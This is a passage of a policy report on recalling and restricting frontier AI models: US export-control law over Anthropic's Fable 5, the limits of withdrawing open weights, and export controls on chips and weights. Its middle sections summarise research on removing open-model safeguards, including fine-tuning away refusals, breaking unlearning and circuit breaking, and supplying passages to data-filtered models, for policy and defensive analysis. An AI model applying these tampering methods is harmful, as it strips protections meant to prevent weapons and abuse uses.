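American export law covers goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Even if a company releases controlled technology to a French citizen in Boston, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a deemed export. The Commerce Department can require a particular company to get a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. Rozenshtein notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

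To apply these rules to Fable's users, Commerce has to show that the model is controlled technology and that answering a prompt releases it. On the first point, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Lutnick's letter doesn't identify any controlled product whose development, production or use would require the models.

The claim about release is harder to defend. A user of a hosted model sees its answers but never its weights, design or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which Commerce explained that potential access to technology isn't a release of it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department also said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access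 Security Act, a bill that would extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't cover it.

Commerce could reply that answering a foreign company's questions can slowly hand over the technology through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with compiled programs, the versions that computers run. The deemed-export rule excludes these programs even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. The comparison counts against Commerce, but it is imperfect because a distiller can copy a useful ability without reconstructing the original.

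Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a particular answer, such as working code for an attack, might itself be controlled technology. This would justify controls on those answers. To cut foreigners off from all answers, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous ones, so the case would again depend on how serious the jailbreak was.

The order's scope is also a problem. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia, but he applied the licence requirement worldwide. The legal case for the order was stronger for the few foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since giving someone the weights probably does release the technology. Rozenshtein points out that these employees could include researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the flaw.

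Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. By then the department had obtained new safeguards and commitments from Anthropic without having to persuade a judge that access is an export.

### An improvised process

Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible but calls the letter "standardless". Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress made much the same complaint on 18 June, when they sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the flaw, and what the company would have to do to get the models back. A company can't easily comply with a rule or challenge it without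 knowing these things.

Kessler's testimony in July confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the decision. They normally review export licence applications, but he said an "is informed" letter doesn't require their review. The lawmakers had also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the emerging-technologies provision that Lutnick also cited. A public consultation about a serious flaw would alert attackers to it. That risk could justify acting quickly and keeping the technical details secret for a few weeks, but it doesn't explain why nobody had written down the criteria in advance.

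Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that companies also couldn't tell which part of the government was in charge. The Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic, while the White House made the request to OpenAI. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, told CNN that the approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless", though he accepts that a government may recall a dangerous model.

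Some people suspected that a grudge lay behind the export order, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its supply-chain label and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens this suspicion, because it suggests that officials were worried about any model with abilities like those of Mythos. But OpenAI only had to delay a launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who blamed Anthropic for describing its product "as a munition in every press release". If governments react like this to frank warnings, other companies may give fewer of them.

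### Why recall costs more as use grows

Fable had been public for three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so few customers can have depended on it heavily. Even so, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told business clients to find every internal tool, sales platform and automated process that called the models, including software that switches to the newest model automatically. They then had to redirect or disable each one and check whether a replacement met their promises to customers and the rules of their industry. A firm with two such tools might finish in a day, but one that had spent a year building its products around a model could need months.

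The shutdown was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it also hindered some of the people defending against them. The Glasswing partners had been using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws, and they lost access to it for two weeks.

The revenue at stake grows too. Anthropic has not said what the recall cost, but its other models stayed available, so the loss was probably modest. At its revenue for July to September, losing every model less than six months old for 19 days would have put about $2.8 billion at risk, although many customers would have used older models instead. Anthropic had also filed confidentially that June to list its shares, and Kahn noted that investors might now doubt whether it could stay at the frontier if the government kept restricting its models. A review before release also disrupts customers, though less than a recall. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI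 Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warn companies that rely on the newest models to expect delays.

Some users become attached to a particular model and don't accept a better one as a replacement. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or a confidant. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice and despite further protests and petitions. OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users were choosing the model each day by then, but given ChatGPT's size, that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

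GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o by most measures, but a technical substitute wasn't enough for users who missed the older model's manner, which OpenAI had accidentally exaggerated in April 2025. A company can keep an earlier model running for businesses to fall back on, but that doesn't help people who are attached to the model it needs to withdraw. Those people may also be the ones a manipulative model harms most.

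### Formal procedure by December 2026

The government developed the review process promised in the June order slowly and out of public view. In late July it was reportedly close to a final version, though Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, found it unclear which models the framework would cover and whether it would really be voluntary. In August, an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports, or by 13 October. That day, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system and listed basic facts that outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers and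 whether a developer may also share a model with foreign governments.

Kessler had told the House committee in July why a company might take part in the review. He said developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's pathway. If he is right, the review is voluntary mainly in the sense that no statute requires it.

On 16 October three federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without being instructed to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices, which mainly concern training and testing and wouldn't determine when a finished model may go on sale.

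Congress was considering several bills that would replace improvisation with rules. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the agency would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The deadline would protect companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency might miss it and let a dangerous model through.

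Anthropic privately circulated its own draft bill, which would make a recall much harder to order. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and it would need the approval of a federal judge. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the June order would have failed this test. A judge who believed Sacks might have allowed the order, but the government would have had to produce its evidence first.

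Tam reports in *United States* that in late November the federal approach remained largely voluntary and none of the mandatory proposals had become law. Commerce therefore entered December with the power it had claimed in June, and developers still had no published standard for when it would use that power again.

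## Withdrawing or safeguarding weights that have been published

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours of receiving the government's letter because it controlled access to every copy. A developer that has published a model's weights can delete only its own upload. Any further limit on the model has to be built into the weights before publication and survive any changes users make to them.

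### Deleting the official copy

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published the language model WizardLM-2 and removed it a few hours later. Every Microsoft model needed approval from the company's Deployment Safety Board before publication, according to a report quoted by Slashdot. The team apologised on 16 April for having "accidentally missed" the toxicity test, according to Android Authority.

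By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and GitHub, 404 Media reports. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, still offered it after the withdrawal as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so a search for the original name might not have found it. Microsoft could have asked these companies to remove their copies, but it could not reach those on private machines.

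Little was at stake in this case. The team had skipped a test rather than found a danger, and WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, an open model that anyone could still download. But a developer that discovered a serious danger a few hours after publication would have had no better way to recall its model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, has spread much further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. It contrasts the model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI could roll back for everyone. If OpenAI found a fault in gpt-oss-120b, it could publish a corrected version, but anyone who wanted to exploit the fault would keep the old one.

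Deletion still does some good. Casper and colleagues note that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop serving it, because many people won't look for another copy or can't run one. But deletion is least effective against the people a government would most want to stop.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Some developers publish a model with filters that screen requests and answers for harmful content, but anyone running the weights can leave the filters out. Tse and colleagues still recommend them because they prevent some accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give companies that build on the model a starting point for their own safeguards.

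Trained refusals are harder to avoid because they are part of the weights. But the information a model refuses to give usually remains in the model, and further training can remove the refusal without removing the information. OpenAI did this to its own model, gpt-oss, before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals of unsafe requests fell close to zero without lowering the model's general abilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which doing this to an older model, Llama 2, cost less than $200 in computing. Users can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data.

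Few people need the skill to alter a model themselves. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups, from ordinary users to well-resourced organisations with abilities like a developer's, and point out that the most skilled can publish an altered model for everyone else to use. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

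### What people have done with altered models

The clearest evidence of harm concerns images. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite, including work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. A hosted service can block such requests and ban the users who make them, but someone who has downloaded an image generator can retrain it for this purpose and share the result.

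For text models the evidence is weaker. Researchers have found open models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but a model's existence doesn't show how much damage it has done. Cyber Daily (2026) reports that CrowdStrike found criminals using password-stealing tools and other malicious scripts "likely written by LLMs" (large language models). CrowdStrike says this lets less skilled attackers work faster and above their own level. But investigators can rarely tell from a script whether it came from a downloaded model or a hosted one, so such findings are evidence about AI in general.

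To measure the marginal risk of open weights, researchers would also have to know what the same criminals would have done without them. Casper and colleagues consider this question unresolved.

Counting known cases is unlikely to show how much open models are misused. The owner of a hosted model can search its logs for abuse and publish the findings, but a model on a private computer sends no logs to its developer. Comparing reported cases may therefore understate the misuse of open models. Counting downloads of models that don't refuse requests would overstate it, since some people want them for fiction or security research. Misuse involving images is easier to study because the picture is itself the harm, and investigators can find both the pictures and the altered models online.

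### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Since users can remove refusals, some researchers try to stop models from learning dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works when someone later tries to teach the model that material. The team, mainly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

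One model saw all the data. For the others, the researchers built a filter with two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a list, which another AI model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on risky areas of biology. About 92 per cent of the documents in the main training set contained too few of these terms to need checking, and went straight through.
2. A small AI classifier read the rest and excluded those it judged dangerous. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, including ordinary biology texts that it should let through.

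Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the list had caught, which was 8.4 per cent of the main training set. They chose to lose many harmless documents to miss fewer dangerous ones.

The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, when random guessing would score 25. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test that didn't show the options side by side. On the harder test the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

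Next they tried to undo the protection by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. This took 10,000 steps, each adjusting the weights slightly. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps. The table compares filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest earlier methods, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous material.

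| What the researchers did to the model | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Trained it further on unrelated text | Protection held | Protection soon failed |
| Trained it further on the missing biology | Protection largely held | Protection failed much sooner |
| Gave it a passage containing the answer | It used the passage | It mostly failed to use the passage |
| Gave it more training and a passage | Protection failed | Protection failed |

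Combining the two methods covered more kinds of attack than either did alone, but still failed against the last one.

The third row shows the main weakness of filtering. A model can still use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it, and many models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the information could read it without the model. This is only partly reassuring, because novices need help understanding and applying technical papers. However, human novices are worse than experts at finding the right paper, and the same may be true of filtered models. Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

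The same weakness makes filtering more attractive for hosted models. A developer could give vaccine researchers access to a library of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else, while both groups use the same model.

Ten thousand steps is also less of an obstacle than it sounds. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour. The filter largely withstood these attacks, but that doesn't show it would withstand an attacker with $100,000. Casper and colleagues doubt that resistance to thousands of steps is a meaningful barrier to misuse. They leave open whether attackers would struggle to obtain suitable training data, which may matter more than the cost of computing.

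O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the models on false biology, using dangerous documents that another AI had rewritten with errors. This didn't improve on filtering and often raised scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that the models still learned enough about the subject from the fake documents to guess well.

### The contrary result for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with much less success. It reused a filter from GPT-4o to remove hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues tested the filtering by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company hadn't cut this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two scored about the same on biology.

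The most likely explanation is that OpenAI filtered out too little of the training data. To take invented numbers, if 1,000 documents describe a technique and a model needs 50 of them to learn it, a filter that removes half still leaves 500, while one that removes 99 per cent leaves only 10. A larger model may need fewer documents to learn the same thing, and gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues don't know whether larger models need stricter filtering.

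The two studies also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested mainly whether models knew certain facts. OpenAI's tests included finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where a model can make up for some missing knowledge by reasoning. And o4-mini is a different model, so it can't show how gpt-oss would have performed with all its biology data. The result is good evidence that light filtering is not enough, but weak evidence that stricter filtering would fail too.

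Developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing they spent finding it, which makes it hard to tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is specialised and most users can do without it. Someone who uses a model to write emails or summarise contracts loses nothing if the model contains little information about modifying viruses. Some biologists do lose something, though they can give the model the papers they need.

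Hacking skills are much harder to separate from useful ones. A model that can find flaws in a program can help the program's owner fix them or help an intruder exploit them, and it learns to do both from ordinary material about how software works. Filtering out enough of that material to stop the model from finding flaws would probably make it a worse programmer, and programming is a large part of what customers pay for.

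Defenders also want open models with these skills. Hugging Face's staff relied on one after the July 2026 break-in, when hosted models refused to help. The same month, CrowdStrike (2026) joined Nvidia and others in the Open Secure AI Alliance, which holds that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in this view because it sells security products, but the Hugging Face case supports the view.

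OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking suggests a further reason. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions, and it hardly improved. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, which have little to do with security. A developer that fixes these faults to make a better office assistant will probably also make the model better at hacking, whatever text it has removed from the training data.

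Kimi K3 was close to the frontier at long programming tasks but far behind it at cyberattacks, so a developer may be able to limit a model's hacking skills somewhat, while keeping its programming ability, by training it less on hacking. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous skills that are closely tied to useful ones.

### Training models to resist changes

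Other researchers start with a finished model and train it so that later changes are less likely to bring the dangerous behaviour back. Some of these methods, called unlearning, try to make the model forget a subject. Developers often report that their defences withstand hostile training on thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack the same defences, even the best fail after several hundred training steps. The few that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

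Unlearning seems to hide knowledge more than erase it. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods. Defences can also withstand one kind of change and fail against another, and nobody has a standard set of attacks that covers every kind. Casper and colleagues suggest applying the defences throughout training instead of at the end, but accept that there may be a fundamental limit to what training can remove from a finished model. They write that someone with enough data can undo any safeguard, so the aim can only be to make undoing it burdensome.

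A developer could instead keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, tie the model to particular hardware, or encrypt it so that it works only with the developer's cooperation. None of these is a true open-weight release, but Casper and colleagues treat them as possible steps toward one. The encryption methods can currently handle models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than K3's 2.8 trillion. Some researchers have also trained models to keep dangerous abilities in a separate module that the developer can remove before publication, but only at small scale.

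### Testing the worst version before release

If users will alter a model, its developer needs to test more than the official version. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to build the most dangerous version it could. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars for computing but could not train an equally good model from scratch. They removed gpt-oss's refusals, then trained one version to do as well as possible at biology and another at hacking.

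They compared the results with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level, and with three open Chinese models. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. The hacking version scored below o3, and neither could break into any of five simulated networks without hints.

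OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available, and this contributed to its decision to go ahead. Its comparison with rival open models probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't give those models the same hostile training. But OpenAI's data and tools were limited, so a well-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

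Results like these depend on who the imagined attacker is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, says developers often leave this vague, and proposes that they specify the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before they begin testing. This would make it harder to choose a weak attacker after seeing the results. It would also let outsiders notice when attackers' tools have improved enough to make a test out of date, which matters because the developer can't withdraw the model once its weights are published.

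OpenAI's test was unusual. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open models of 2025, each from a different organisation, to see which safeguards it mentioned.

| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Tests of deliberately altered versions | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
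| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace the model or its descendants | 0 of 10 |

Developers may do more than they report, and some of the six mention their data in only a few sentences. The survey ended in October 2025. Casper and colleagues think companies have little incentive to develop these safeguards because the work is expensive and the result will always be imperfect.

### Tracing a model's descendants

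Tracing could help a hosting site find renamed copies of a withdrawn model, or help investigators work out which model a criminal tool came from, but it can't stop anyone from using a model. One method is to hide an identifying pattern, called a watermark, in the weights. Ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, merging two models or compressing one to save memory can make current watermarks undetectable.

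Another method compares the weights of two models to estimate whether one descends from the other. Each comparison takes little compute, but comparing every pair among 10,000 models requires about 50 million comparisons, and Hugging Face hosts far more than 10,000 models. Descent is harder to trace for models with several parents, and distillation can transfer abilities without copying any weights.

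In principle, a developer could also prove mathematically how it trained a model, such as by showing that it left out certain data. A buyer could then check a claim about filtering without seeing the developer's secrets. Producing such a proof for a large model takes far too much computing power today.

### Stricter thresholds for publishing weights

Since none of these safeguards is reliable, much depends on the decision to publish. The framework that Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.AI published in 2026 is unusual because it comes partly from a company that has to make this decision. Under the framework, developers should consider four things together: what a capable attacker could do with the model, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society can withstand the harm. They should then place the model in one of three zones, on the assumption that someone will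 remove its safeguards.

| Zone | Risk, including from altered versions | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further safeguards | Release in stages, admit approved users only, or host the model while deciding about the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

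Under the framework, a capability that would be acceptable in a hosted model can put an open one in the yellow or red zone. Developers should test again after any material change, such as new training data or the ability to use tools. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework relies on hosting sites and other companies to limit the damage.

The framework gives no numerical thresholds for open models and accepts that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. A company under pressure to release could therefore choose the conclusion that allows it to, without breaking any rule. Judging how much harm society can withstand is especially difficult because published weights reach every country at once, so a cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared country as well as its own.

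Z.AI says it released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is more than Z.AI mentioned in the documentation for its earlier GLM-4.5, though the account is the company's own.

Toh and Jain propose that regulators sort models into three tiers and ban anyone from publishing the weights of the most capable models. They argue that testing an original model provides little information about its descendants, which anyone can create without further review. Tse and colleagues try to address this objection by testing the most dangerous descendant they can build, but they acknowledge that risk estimates remain more uncertain for open models than for hosted ones.

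## Export controls on chips, weights and copying

A developer that publishes weights usually decides for itself whether the model is too dangerous to release. An export control lets a government overrule that decision when the model, or the hardware needed to build it, would leave the country. In autumn 2026 the United States and China both moved to extend their controls. China proposed requiring licences to export its most capable models, and the United States restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad.

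### How an export control works

Under export controls, a government lists an item, says when sending it abroad requires a licence, makes the exporter responsible for getting one, and punishes anyone who exports without a required licence. American controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022, are the best-developed example in AI.

Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains the version the Commerce Department adopted a year later. The list covers chips above a set level of performance, as well as chips with high performance for their size, because a buyer could otherwise combine many smaller chips to match a restricted one. An exporter needs a licence to send a listed chip to China, which officials refuse by default. The rule also applies to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and to many chips made outside the United States with American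 technology. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

Export controls work fairly well for chips because few companies can make them, a leading developer needs thousands, and someone has to ship them. A model's weights are a file that anyone with access can copy in hours. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help with open models, but only at the right chokepoints, the stages where regulating a few actors affects many.

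| What the government wants to control | Who can be made to comply | Main way around the control |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers, resellers and data centres | Smuggling through third countries |
| Rented computing power | Data centres and their suppliers | Customers who hide who owns them |
| Unpublished weights | The developer and any partner with a copy | Theft, or publishing the weights |
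| Published weights | Hosting sites and cloud companies within reach | Copies already held elsewhere |
| Distillation | The hosted model's developer, which can close accounts | Resellers and false identities |

### Chips and rented computing power

For four years, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could often rent them from data centres in South-East Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

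On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this, due to take effect three days later. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

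That limit is tight for a company training a leading model. If each chip manages 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate for training, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, a common legal threshold for the most powerful models. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs so far used about a fifth as many operations, which would still take 750 chips two years. Renting 700 chips from each of several data centres would not avoid the limit, because the centres would have to be linked and share work to train one model, and the rule counts such centres together. The limit matters less for running a finished model, since a single server can hold Kimi K3.

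The rule also applies to chips already outside the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign data centre may need permission if it starts renting existing chips to a Chinese customer. Centres that already do so on a large scale have 90 days to get a licence. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers must also consider any Chinese company for which their direct customer trains or provides models. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use.

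Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their purpose, because the US Commerce Department thinks chips sent there are more likely to reach banned users. US-based companies are exempt if their suppliers report each month.

A court might find that the Commerce Department has exceeded its legal authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export. The department had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed.

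Nobody outside the companies knows how many restricted chips Chinese developers use. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which exporters may not send to China. Even if true, this wouldn't prove smuggling, because the companies could have rented some of the chips legally before November.

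### Weights and distillation

The United States had a specific control on weights for less than two years and never enforced it. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations to the export control list. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded any model whose weights were public. The November 2026 chip rule formally repealed the control. The Commerce Department can still write to an individual company and require it to get a licence, as it did with Fable 5.

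The June letter to Anthropic was stricter than the Biden rules in its treatment of foreigners inside the United States. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted them from its controls on emerging technologies because it worried about the effect on American business.

Customs officers can't see model weights cross a border, so a government has to rely on developers' contracts and records of who accessed the files. Companies that don't release their weights already protect them for commercial reasons, so a licence requirement would matter mainly when a company wanted to send a copy abroad, for example to a partner's data centre, or give one to a foreign employee.

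In distillation, only the model's answers cross the border, and lawyers doubt that ordinary answers count as controlled technology. A government can instead punish the company it suspects of copying. For example, the Commerce Department could add a Chinese developer to its Entity List, and suppliers would then need a licence to sell it American chips or software. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation after K3 came out. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some officials also suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation, which led the industry to campaign against a ban.

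Sanctions might deter future copying by companies that depend on American suppliers, if the government can reliably identify which companies copied. They would not affect models already trained by copying.

### Why American law leaves out published information

American export rules generally don't cover published technology or software, meaning anything made available to the public without limits on passing it on. Under the 2025 rule on model weights, which is no longer in force, a company would have needed a licence to send a controlled model to one customer in Brazil, but not to put the same file on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

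The exclusion makes more sense for ordinary research than for weights. Once information is public, a licence can't keep it from foreigners, and scientists could hardly work if they needed permission for every article. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, also limits the government's power to demand such permission.

But the exclusion has exceptions. Since 2020, Commerce has controlled certain computer files for making gun parts with a 3D printer, even when someone posts them online. It could try to write a similar exception for weights. Whether the courts would accept it depends partly on how they read a series of encryption cases.

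### The encryption cases

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. The district court ruled the following year that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech.

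In 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. United States* that the licensing system was unconstitutional because it forced people to get permission before they spoke, gave officials almost unlimited discretion, and didn't guarantee a firm deadline or a prompt hearing before a judge. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the larger panel never ruled. The opinion is influential but does not bind later courts because it was withdrawn. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, but that courts must also consider what the code does when a computer runs it.

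The US government gave up most of its export controls on strong encryption partly because foreign companies were already selling it and taking business from American companies. Developers of open-weight models now make much the same commercial argument.

Weights differ from Bernstein's program in ways that favour the government. The judges in his 1999 case stressed that cryptographers read and write source code to exchange ideas, and they did not extend their ruling to all software. A training algorithm sets a model's weights, and nobody can read trillions of them the way cryptographers read source code. That makes weights more like a compiled program, which only a computer can use. But researchers do study weights, and publishing them lets other scientists check a result. A court could protect the training code and the paper describing the model and still allow the government to restrict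 the weights.

Weights are also easier to contain before publication than encryption software was. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages. Printing the weights of Kimi K3 would take 560 million pages, at 5,000 numbers to a page.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. The *Bernstein* opinion suggests that such a system would need written criteria, a deadline for the decision, and quick access to a judge. These protections would also help developers find out in advance which models they may publish.

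The comparison with encryption is less useful for judging whether controls are wise. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, though it also helps criminals hide, whereas a model's ability to help design a virus does not mostly protect its users.

### China's draft of October 2026

China's system also starts from a list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. Exporters would need a licence to send restricted technologies abroad and could not export prohibited ones.

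The draft would prohibit the export of some tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. Large models trained on what China calls "core data" would also be prohibited. For general-purpose models, the most important entry is a restricted one. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it covers the weights, source code and architecture of any model that meets at least one of these conditions:

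- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, although four had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each active parameter, so a very large model can stay below the threshold if it uses few of its parameters at a time. K3 activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, so Moonshot would have to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. A model of the same size that used every parameter would get there after 6 trillion tokens.

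A developer could avoid the second threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The third is harder to avoid but vague. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count, and a model could qualify through its performance, safety, training efficiency or number of requests. A popular model is not necessarily dangerous, and ChinaTalk reads the rules for leading models as aimed mainly at protecting intellectual property. In its explanation, quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the commerce ministry also mentions preventing misuse and keeping AI "under human control".

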